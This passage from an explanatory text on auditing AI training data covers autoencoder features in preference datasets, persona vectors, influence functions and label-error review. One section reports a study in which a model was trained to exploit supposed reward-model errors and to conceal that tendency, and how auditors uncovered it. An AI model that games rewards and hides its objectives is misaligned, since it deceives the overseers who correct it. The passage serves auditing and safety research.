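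They applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 preference mixture. They left out questions with a factually correct answer, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The table lists some of the features they found.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
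|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
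| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The preference datasets often conflict. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly mix several such datasets, so their models get contradictory training signals that may have gone unnoticed.

A model also cannot learn a preference about something if the answers in the dataset never differ on it. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model was asked for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. The first two steps of the method need no preference labels, so a developer can check for such gaps before paying annotators.

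### Votes against refusals

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Refusal had the largest effect of any feature there and appeared in 16% of the answer pairs. In the pairs with the highest values for this feature, one model typically refused a toxic request correctly, while the other often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. They also tended to reject answers that avoided sexual descriptions, even after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

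The voters presumably did prefer the answers they chose, so these votes are not label errors, but a developer may still not want a model to learn from them. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The study reports this gain of 37 percentage points as 37%. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change measurably.

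Guessing would score 25% on those safety questions, so the original reward model had learned to favour unsafe answers. The corrected model still got more than half of them wrong. The experiment did not include training a chatbot with the reward model. Flipping more labels would not necessarily help, since pairs further down the list may contain needless refusals that voters were right to reject.

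The same votes determine LMArena's public ranking of models. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 flipped labels, 16 of 30 changed by at least 50 points.

Some features reflect taste and need no correction. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single rule for everyone would ignore that minority, so a developer could let users choose the format.

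### Differences between datasets and unexpected correlations

Jiang and colleagues use a much larger autoencoder to examine any text, with or without preference labels. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and the autoencoder converts the model's internal activations on each token (a word or part of a word) into 65,536 features. For each feature, the method keeps its highest value in the document. To compare two datasets, the method calculates the share of documents in each where a feature is active, then subtracts one share from the other. A language model then rewrites the descriptions of the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten findings.

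In one comparison of answers to the same prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than nine other models did. In another, LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned to handle images, sometimes inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its answers, which an auditor would be unlikely to think of checking for.

Having a language model read the same documents and list the differences took two to eight times as many tokens as using the autoencoder. The autoencoder saves the most tokens when there are many datasets. Comparing every pair among ten datasets takes 45 comparisons, so a language model would have to read each dataset nine times, while the autoencoder processes each one once.

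The features can also reveal properties that occur together unusually often. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))] / −ln P(both)

The measure is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that 4 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 5 contain many emojis, and all the Croatian texts are among those 5. Then P(both) is 0.004, and the measure is ln 200 / 5.52 = 0.96. The method keeps only pairs of features whose descriptions have different meanings, to skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

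Jiang and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder could find hidden correlations by mixing ten artificial texts with 990 ordinary ones. Some of the artificial texts combined Croatian with emojis, and others gave baseball rules in slang. The autoencoder found the planted correlations, but a language model that read the whole collection sometimes missed them, depending on how the texts were shuffled. In 5,000 real internet comments, the autoencoder's features for offensive language occurred together with its features for race, gender and religion.

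A high score alone is weak evidence of a meaningful correlation, because two features that each occur in only one text score 1 if it is the same text. The 61,521 described features also form about 1.9 billion pairs. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model check a selection of the pairs, and its labels confirmed stronger correlations than the other methods they tried had found. People still had to read the texts to see which correlations mattered.

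In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, features for mathematics and lists in the prompt correlated with a "hope" feature in the answer. Many of the mathematics answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A label check would miss this pattern because each answer could be right. The researchers then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, most often when a problem had several parts and a named character, and even for some programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, built on the same base model, never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data.

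### Predicting what training will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made predictions from a preference dataset and then trained a model to test them. They used Dolci, a public dataset for training chatbots. Large autoencoders often split one behaviour into many narrow features, so the researchers first grouped features that tend to be active together. For each group of features and each cluster of similar pairs, they calculated

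difference = mean score inside the cluster − mean score outside it

where the score is positive if the chosen answer shows the features more than the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer contains more praise for the user in 40% of physics pairs and the rejected answer does in 10%, for a mean score of 0.30. If the figures elsewhere are 25% and 20%, the mean is 0.05 and the difference is 0.25. Subtracting the outside score removes effects common to the whole dataset, for example those that arise because chosen answers are longer.

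The researchers clustered the pairs in two ways. The first grouped them by their prompts, which reveals behaviour tied to a particular kind of request. The second grouped them by what the two answers were about, regardless of which one the annotator chose, and kept only differences that had the same sign in two halves of the data. This filter is weak because a difference due to chance would pass it half the time.

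They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's preference pairs with DPO and measured how the features in its answers changed. Predictions based on answer topics explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes, and predictions based on prompts explained 58%. Many of the prompt clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. The 90% figure comes from test prompts drawn from Dolci, and the same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measurements. The figure also does not show that the descriptions of the features were right.

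Tests of behaviour give more independent evidence. The search had found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. After training on Dolci, models from two families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refused fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which was an improvement. Four narrower behaviours increased, as predicted from the search: flattery in answers about physics, fan fiction on taboo subjects, knowledge of which benchmark a question came from, and invented web links in answers on sensitive topics.

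Preventing these changes was harder than predicting them. Bhalla and colleagues tried removing examples, adding instructions to the training prompts, altering the model's activations and subtracting a feature's score from the reward. These corrections greatly reduced most of the traits they had planted by rewriting 5% of the data, such as cheerfulness or constant talk of goblins. Of the four narrow behaviours that occurred naturally, only invented links showed a statistically reliable reduction, even with the best correction. Filtering out the fan fiction failed, possibly because an earlier training stage used a much larger set of similar texts. An audit of one dataset can therefore miss the main source of a behaviour.

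### Screening for a trait named in advance

An auditor who already has a particular trait in mind, such as flattery, can look for it directly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how. A program generates prompts that lead a model to give answers with and without the trait. The persona vector is the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets of answers. To score a training example, the method compares the training answer with the answer that the model would have given anyway:

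score = *v* · (activations on training answer − activations on model's own answer)

Suppose the vector *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the activations on the training answer are (2, 3), and those on the model's own answer are (1, 1). The difference between the activations is (1, 2), so the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and training on this example should strengthen the trait. If the model's own answer already gave (2, 3), the score would be 0, because the example would teach the model nothing about the trait.

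Anthropic's researchers scored examples from a million real chatbot conversations for traits such as flattery, then trained models on high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly chosen examples. Examples that scored high for flattery produced the most flattery, and low-scoring ones usually produced the least. The pattern held even after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples looked harmless. For instance, requests for romantic role-play scored high for flattery, and answers to vague questions encouraged a model to make things up.

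Persona vectors can find these indirect causes, but only for a trait that someone has already named. An auditor is unlikely to think to check whether a dataset teaches a model to write "I hope it is correct". Open-ended discovery can suggest such a trait, and the auditor can then build a vector for it and score every example.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared persona vectors with influence functions, an older way to trace behaviour back to training data. An influence function estimates how much a behaviour φ would change if one training example counted slightly more:

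influence = −∇φ · *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*

Here ∇φ describes how the behaviour depends on the model's weights, and ∇*L* describes how the loss on the training example depends on them. *H* describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Usually φ is the model's loss on one particular answer, so examples that merely share words with that answer can rank high. The researchers' method, Concept Influence, instead uses the activation of a persona vector as φ. For an answer that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned laws and identity checks, the standard method returned texts about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence returned texts about criminality and conspiracy theories.

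To test the rankings, they fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half of the examples contained faults such as harmful medical advice, insecure code or arithmetic mistakes. They then removed the examples that ranked highest for an "evil" trait and retrained the models. All the methods could lower the trait this way, and Concept Influence did best overall. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

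| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Persona vector, training answer only | 57 |
| Persona vector, compared with the model's own answer | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At these speeds, scoring a million examples would take about 16 hours with the fastest method and two weeks with the slowest. The fastest method sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't resemble an evil remark. But it gave the best result on a real collection of assistant conversations. A model trained on the 5% of examples it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and scored 0.8 out of 100 for evil instead of 2.3. Both scores are low, and Kowal and colleagues picked this result as the best of many settings, so the true advantage may be smaller.

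### A search for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether auditors could find the cause of a model's behaviour without knowing what to look for. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors, and it began to exploit the other five as well. It had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly. The researchers also trained it not to disclose this tendency.

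Four teams then investigated the model. Three could use its weights and a sample of its training data, in which the invented documents made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts (0.01%).

| Team | Access | What led to the documents | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and data | An autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and data | Strange behaviour, then an autoencoder feature | 31 |
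| 3 | Model and data, no autoencoders | Keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find them | Over 70 |

A team reading texts at random would need to read about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one of the invented documents. That would take 500 hours at a minute per text. Team 1 instead gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active. One of them was most active on the invented documents. Team 3 got the model to mention reward models by writing the beginning of its answers. The team was about to search for that term when a search for a fictional person's name turned up one of the documents.

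The result is strong evidence that access to training data helps, but weak evidence that autoencoders do. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. The organisers split it after one member found the documents within 90 minutes, so team 1's time is the fastest individual result and not typical of what a team would need. Marks and colleagues later used team 1's sentence as a query in an ordinary embedding search, which needs no access to the model. One of the documents was the 20th result, whereas team 1 had looked through almost 200 features to find the right one.

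Autoencoders did have an advantage when the auditor had an example of the strange behaviour but no description of it. An embedding search using a recipe with misplaced chocolate usually did not find the documents about reward models, but the same recipe could activate the relevant autoencoder feature. The task was easier than many real audits because the documents explicitly described what the model had learned, whereas no single text in Dolci or LMArena explains the pattern.

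### Wrong descriptions and missing features

A feature may be real even if its description is wrong. Movva and colleagues check each description by having a language model judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. They keep the description if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, though it would account for only 3% of the variation in the feature. Many descriptions have much stronger correlations, but an auditor should check the actual figure and read pairs with high, middling and low feature values.

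Some annotators had written down why they chose an answer, which provides another check on the features. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features clearly carry information, but some descriptions are so broad that they often match by chance.

The autoencoder may also lack a feature for what the auditor needs to find. Movva and colleagues' 32 features describe common differences, and the rarest one in their main list of examples occurs in 4% of pairs. A pattern in 0.1% of the data would probably not get its own feature. In the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used, about 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no description, possibly because the company that made it had removed many harmful ones. An auditor looking for harmful content might need those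 features.

A concept can also be spread over many features. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that bold type in Markdown and in LaTeX may have separate features, in which case correcting only one would leave part of the habit in place. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. In the hidden-objective exercise, autoencoders trained only on ordinary text and the invented documents learned clearer features for the reward-model errors than those also trained on a small amount of chat data.

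How well the features explain annotators' choices varies widely between datasets. Movva and colleagues compared predictions from the 32 features with those of a reward model trained on the full text. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. An audit of HH-RLHF based on these features would therefore miss most of what a reward model can learn from the dataset.

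### Comparison with a language model that reads samples

The simplest alternative is to give a language model some of the texts and ask what stands out. Jiang and colleagues tried this on datasets with a known difference, such as films of one genre compared with other films. A judge scored each answer 1 if it named the difference, 0.5 if it was related to it and 0 if it was wrong.

| Known difference | Autoencoder | Language model reading the texts |
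|---|---|---|
| Film genre | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Tone of an answer | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The reader did better than the autoencoder on genres and about equally well on tones. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers scored five features for the autoencoder and a single sentence for the reader. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were indirect. For answers rewritten in an "organized" tone, for example, one feature was "Q/A transition points in educational content".

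A large difference that runs through a whole dataset is therefore easy to find by reading. The autoencoder has a clearer advantage with rare combinations, such as the ten planted texts. In Tulu 3's data, it also found the "hope" correlation that the reader had missed. The reader in both tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jiang and colleagues chose partly for its low cost. A stronger model might miss less but would cost more.

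Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method for preference data with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads individual pairs of responses, proposes principles that might explain the annotators' choices and groups similar ones. Each method produced ten features for each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 from the autoencoder and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted the annotators' choices. The Inverse Constitutional AI features did not include LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers or for headings and lists.

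When the researchers put both sets of features into one regression, 34 of the autoencoder's and 21 of the reader's remained significant, so each method had found something the other had missed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reader had eight significant features and the autoencoder had four.

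## Dividing the review budget and correcting the data

An auditor with a fixed number of reviews has to divide them between flagged items, a random sample of unflagged items, and items that test suspected subgroups. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 items, software flags 5,000 of them, and the auditor can pay for 6,500 reviews. One reasonable division is this:

| Items to review | Reviews | What the reviews measure |
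|---|---|---|
| All flagged items | 5,000 | Which flagged labels are wrong, and the precision of the flags |
| Random unflagged items | 500 | How many errors the software missed |
| New items from five suspected subgroups | 1,000 | Whether the model does worse on those subgroups |

The auditor sets the labelling rules and the flagging threshold before drawing the samples. The auditor then mixes all 6,500 items into one queue, because reviewers who knew which ones the software had flagged would expect errors in them. A second reviewer checks every label that the first one rejects.

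Reviewing items at random instead of reviewing the flagged ones would waste most of the budget. If half of the flagged labels and 1% of the others are wrong, reviewing 5,000 flagged items finds 2,500 errors, while reviewing 5,000 random items finds about 170.

Without the sample of unflagged items, the auditor could not tell how much the software had missed. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, the review of scanned documents, confident learning missed the most errors when it used the most accurate of the eleven models. With that model, it flagged 2.2% of the test pages and found only 10.5% of the wrong or doubtful labels. By those figures, nearly 11% of the unflagged pages had such labels, so an auditor checking a random 100 of them would have found about 11 and discovered the problem in an hour or two.

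Without the subgroup tests, the auditor would miss failures on correctly labelled items. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the data contributes about five items to the random 500, too few to estimate its error rate. If the auditor tests 200 items from that subgroup and finds an error rate of 20%, compared with 10% for the whole dataset, the gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16. The auditor can estimate the rate for the whole dataset from the other two parts of the budget, as long as flagged items get 5% of the total weight and unflagged items get 95%.

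### Estimating the errors that the software missed

Suppose the reviewers find 2,500 wrong labels among the 5,000 flagged items and 5 among the 500 random unflagged ones. The 95,000 unflagged items then contain about

95,000 × 5/500 = 950

more errors, and the software's recall is about

2,500 / (2,500 + 950) = 72%

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval for the error rate among unflagged items runs from 0.43% to 2.32%, or roughly 410 to 2,200 missed errors. Recall is therefore between 53% (2,500/4,700) and 86% (2,500/2,910).

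Lawyers have the same problem when software searches millions of documents for evidence. They use "elusion" to mean the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in that field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate any elusion rate to within 2 percentage points. In this example, 2 points would be 1,900 items, but the estimate is more precise when errors are rare. If 24 of 2,400 sampled unflagged items had wrong labels, the interval would be about 640 to 1,410 missed errors, and recall would be between 64% and 80%. Halving the width of the recall interval therefore takes almost five times as many reviews.

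Small samples tend to make recall look too high. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. When reviewers check 100 documents from the search results and 100 from the rest, the average estimate is 31%. About one time in 20, the second sample contains no relevant documents, and recall appears to be 100%. Similarly, in a dataset audit, if the 500 sampled unflagged items contained no errors, the 95,000 they were drawn from could still contain about 720, and recall could be as low as 78%.

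Webber found that spending about 20% of the reviews on the search results and 80% on the rest gives nearly the narrowest interval for recall, though it makes precision less certain. That division suits an auditor who only wants to measure how well the software works, but one who also wants to correct labels should review more flagged items. In this example, finding an error takes two reviews among flagged items and 100 among the others.

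The estimate is also sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly reject 0.5% of correct labels, the sample of 500 will contain two or three false errors on average, adding about 475 to the estimate of missed errors. The second reviewer's check should remove many of these. The auditor should also look at what the confirmed errors have in common, since three errors of the same kind may point to a subgroup that the software misses.

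### Relabelling in order of priority

When the budget does not cover all the flagged items, reviewers should start with those that are likely to be wrong and easy to settle. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank each item by

score = −ln *p*(given label) − *H*

The first term is the loss. *H* is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several labels.

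Suppose two photographs are labelled "cat". For the first, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and "cat" 0.05. The loss is 3.00 and the entropy is 0.20, so subtracting the entropy from the loss gives a score of 2.80. For the second, the model gives "cat" 0.04 and "dog", "fox" and "wolf" 0.32 each. The loss is higher, at 3.22, but the entropy is 1.22, so the score is 2.00. Both labels are probably wrong, but people are more likely to disagree about the second photograph, and settling its label would take more reviews.

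Reviewers label the top-ranked item until one label has more votes than any other. The original label counts as a vote, so one new answer can confirm it, but overturning it takes at least two. From time to time, the auditor retrains the model on the corrected labels and ranks the remaining items again.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated this process on photographs that each had labels from about 51 people, drawing each new label at random from that photograph's existing labels. They also used 26,684 chest X-rays that radiologists had rechecked. Even their simplest model reached 90% correct labels with 40% as many new labels as random selection needed on the photographs, and a third as many on the X-rays. The simulated reviewers answered independently, so real reviewers who share a misconception would do worse.

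In another test, 30% of the labels on 5,000 training photographs were wrong. Relabelling about a third of the photographs raised a classifier's accuracy from 64.1% to between 68.4% and 70.9%, depending on which model ranked the photographs for review. Training on entirely correct labels gave 73.6%. A classifier first trained on unlabelled images gained much less, from 78.7% to 80.3%, because the wrong labels had harmed it less.

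The researchers recommend correcting the evaluation labels before the training labels. In one comparison, two classifiers had true accuracies of 69.9% and 65.8%, but with 40% of the evaluation labels wrong they scored 45.9% and 46.5%, so the worse one appeared slightly better. After reviewers had relabelled 10% of the items, the two were practically tied. After 20%, the better one led by 0.6 points, though both scores were still far too low, at about 55%. The model that ranks items for review should not be one of those under evaluation, because its biases affect which labels reviewers see.

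### Choosing a correction

Relabelling is only one possible correction, and the right choice depends on what the reviewers found.

| Finding | Correction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Another label is clearly right | Relabel the item | Cheap relabelling can add errors |
| Competent reviewers disagree | Keep a soft label | Each item needs several answers |
| No label fits, or the item is unusable | Remove the item | A rare subgroup may disappear |
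| One label covers two different things | Split the class | Every item with that label needs a new review |
| The model fails on a subgroup with few examples | Collect more examples | New items may differ from the old ones |
| The model fails on a subgroup with enough examples | Train to protect the worst group | Results for other groups may get worse |

Relabelling could fix only about a third of the errors in the scanned-document collection. Of all 400,000 pages, 3.8% belonged in a different category, 5.2% fitted none of the 16 categories, and 1.5% fitted more than one. Those that fitted none included placeholders reading "image not available". Most of these placeholders were labelled "advertisement", and all 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every placeholder in the test set. Removing such pages loses nothing useful. The team's corrected version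 also leaves out pages that fitted more than one category, because the benchmark allows one label per page, but the team could have kept them by using soft labels.

ChestX-ray14's "emphysema" label, which covers both a lung disease and air trapped under the skin, is a good candidate for splitting. Sometimes a new rule is enough, as when the document reviewers found scanned cheques in both "budget" and "invoice" and assigned them all to "budget", where they were more common.

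Software can suggest a new label, but a person should usually confirm it. The label-swap test from Li and colleagues proposed the true class for between 39% and 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset, with a median of 73%. Accepting every suggestion would typically leave about a quarter of those items with another wrong label. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* assumes that every detected error gets the right label, but acknowledges that this often doesn't happen in practice.

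### What correction does to the trained model

Removing mislabeled images helps most when there are many of them and the flags are precise. Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained their classifiers in 22 settings, most with between 9% and 60% of the labels wrong. Accuracy rose in every setting, by 11.5 percentage points on average and by at least 28 points in those where 60% of the labels had been replaced at random. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than 2 points, so the gain depended on which images were removed. On datasets with clean labels, removing the few flagged images made almost no difference.

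Accuracy also depended on what share of the removed images had wrong labels. In the 11 settings that used one type of network, that share was about 94% for the label-swap test, and average accuracy after removal was 90.2%. Removing the same number of images with the highest loss gave 85.8%, because a quarter of those images had correct labels.

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports no benefit from correcting suspected label errors in the data for a model that predicts which apps Google will remove from its store. Dropping 264,694 flagged apps, about a third of the dataset, lowered the model's AUC by 0.023. Dropping only the apps on which the detection methods agreed, or flipping their labels, made almost no difference. The test labels contained the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a real improvement may not have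 shown up in the test.

The document collection shows how this can happen. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model the researchers trained, scored 94.8% on the original test labels and 94.6% on the corrected ones, although correction should have raised its score by removing many unfair penalties. On the test pages whose label had changed, it predicted the old, wrong label 76% of the time. It had learned the annotators' mistakes, and the original test labels counted them as correct. All 13 models retrained on corrected labels gained 2.2 to 2.8 points of accuracy on the corrected test pages. An auditor who corrects only the training labels may therefore see a better model get a lower score.

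A cleaner training set does not always produce a better model, even when the test labels are good. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) compares three rules for choosing a training subset from a collection of small photographs, some of which have wrong labels. The subset with the fewest wrong labels gave the lowest accuracy, 77.4%, and the one with the most gave the highest, 81.9%. The cleanest subset consisted mainly of easy images, which have low losses but do little to help the model learn difficult cases.

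### How removal affects small subgroups

Automatic removal can delete most of a subgroup while hardly changing the size of the dataset. Suppose the software flags 5,000 of 100,000 items. A rare subgroup has 500 items, all correctly labeled, and 300 of them are flagged because they look unusual. Removing every flagged item shrinks the dataset by 5% but the subgroup by 60%. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* warns that a minority class or group might vanish.

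This happened in a test on photographs of skin lesions in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025). About 20% of the labels were wrong, and the training method kept only items with a low loss. It kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the most common class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labelled image of two less common classes, and the model's accuracy on those two classes was zero. Their correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels elsewhere, so a single threshold could not separate correct labels from wrong ones.

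Methods that remove data to save computing time can have the same effect. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, found that one such method had among the best average accuracy on a dataset with 100 classes, but deleted some classes entirely when it kept only 10% of the images. They instead let the amount kept from each class depend on the model's error rate:

share of class kept ∝ 1 − accuracy on that class

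Suppose two classes have 500 images each, with accuracies of 90% and 70%, and the auditor wants to keep half the images. The error rates are 10% and 30%, so the method keeps 125 images from the easier class and 375 from the harder one, chosen at random within each class. When Vysogorets and colleagues removed half the 100-class dataset this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. The auditor must know each item's class or group to use this method. The method also doesn't detect wrong labels, and may keep too many images from a class whose high error rate comes from bad labels.

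Removing data can also affect groups of people unequally. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested filters that remove harmful text from the data used to train language models. The filters reduced harmful content but also worsened the under-representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues examined whether common error-detection methods flag people of different sexes, races and ages at different rates.

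Before removing anything, an auditor should compare the share of items flagged in each known subgroup and have people review the subgroups with the highest shares. A high share may mean that the labels there really are worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapted confident learning to measure how common suspected errors are in each demographic group, and in which direction they go. For hidden subgroups, the auditor can cluster the flagged items and review a few from each cluster. Doubtful items in small clusters are safer to relabel or keep than to delete.

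### Training to protect the worst group

If a subgroup has correct labels and the model still fails on it, the auditor can change how the model learns. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all items. Group-robust training minimises the average loss of the group that currently does worst:

minimise max<sub>g</sub> (average loss in group *g*)

Suppose the average loss is 0.20 on 900 ordinary X-rays and 1.00 on 100 bedside ones, for an overall average of 0.28. A change to the model would raise the loss on ordinary X-rays to 0.25 and lower the loss on bedside ones to 0.60. Ordinary training would reject the change because the overall average would rise to 0.285, but group-robust training would accept it because the worst group's loss would fall to 0.60.

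A simpler approach is to show the model more examples from the failing group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) tests this on bird photographs in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. The method searched for birds on the unusual background and gave them more weight in training. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the larger groups fell by one or two points. The search selected about twice as many images as it should have, but this mattered little because giving an ordinary image extra weight does far less harm than deleting a rare one. The result comes from a single training run on one dataset, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

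Wrong labels can undermine this kind of training, because a mislabelled item often has a high loss, and a method that gives more weight to high-loss items will make the model learn the mistake more thoroughly. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) avoids this by using a smaller set with checked labels and known groups to set the weights of the other training items. Nearly all the mislabelled items from the minority groups got weights close to zero, and accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly even when 40% of the labels outside the checked set were wrong. The items that reviewers check in the subgroup tests could supply such a set, but the auditor would then need different items to test the retrained model.

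Giving a subgroup extra weight cannot replace missing data. If the subgroup has only ten patients, counting each one ten times still gives the model only ten patients to learn from, and it may memorise them. The hospital would do better to collect more X-rays from that subgroup, and until then to have a radiologist read the subgroup's X-rays.

### What an audit report should contain

Other people can judge an audit only if they know how the auditor chose the items and who reviewed them. A report should include:

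- the sampling method, the number of items drawn from each part of the dataset, and the weights used to combine them
- the reviewers' number and qualifications, their written rules, what they could see, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements
- the flagging method, the data its model was trained on, the threshold and when the auditor chose it
- the number of unflagged items checked and errors found, with an interval for the missed errors and for recall
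- every subgroup tested, including those that showed no gap, with sample sizes and any correction for multiple tests
- the number of items relabelled, removed or left undecided in each class and known subgroup, with the original labels kept alongside the new ones.

Auditors have an incentive to leave the subgroups they rejected out of their reports, even though one significant gap in 40 tests is much weaker evidence than one in two tests. They also have an incentive to keep the sample of unflagged items small. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search can make it look better by checking fewer of the items it left out.

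The document audit provides most of this information. Seven volunteer undergraduates checked all 400,000 labels over about two years, using written criteria that the researchers published. The project lead reviewed every label that the students rejected or were unsure about, and a sample of those they accepted. Agreement on 1,500 documents was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.74 on a version of the measure for more than two reviewers. But those documents came from five categories that included only one of the five with the highest error rates, so agreement on the difficult categories may have been lower.
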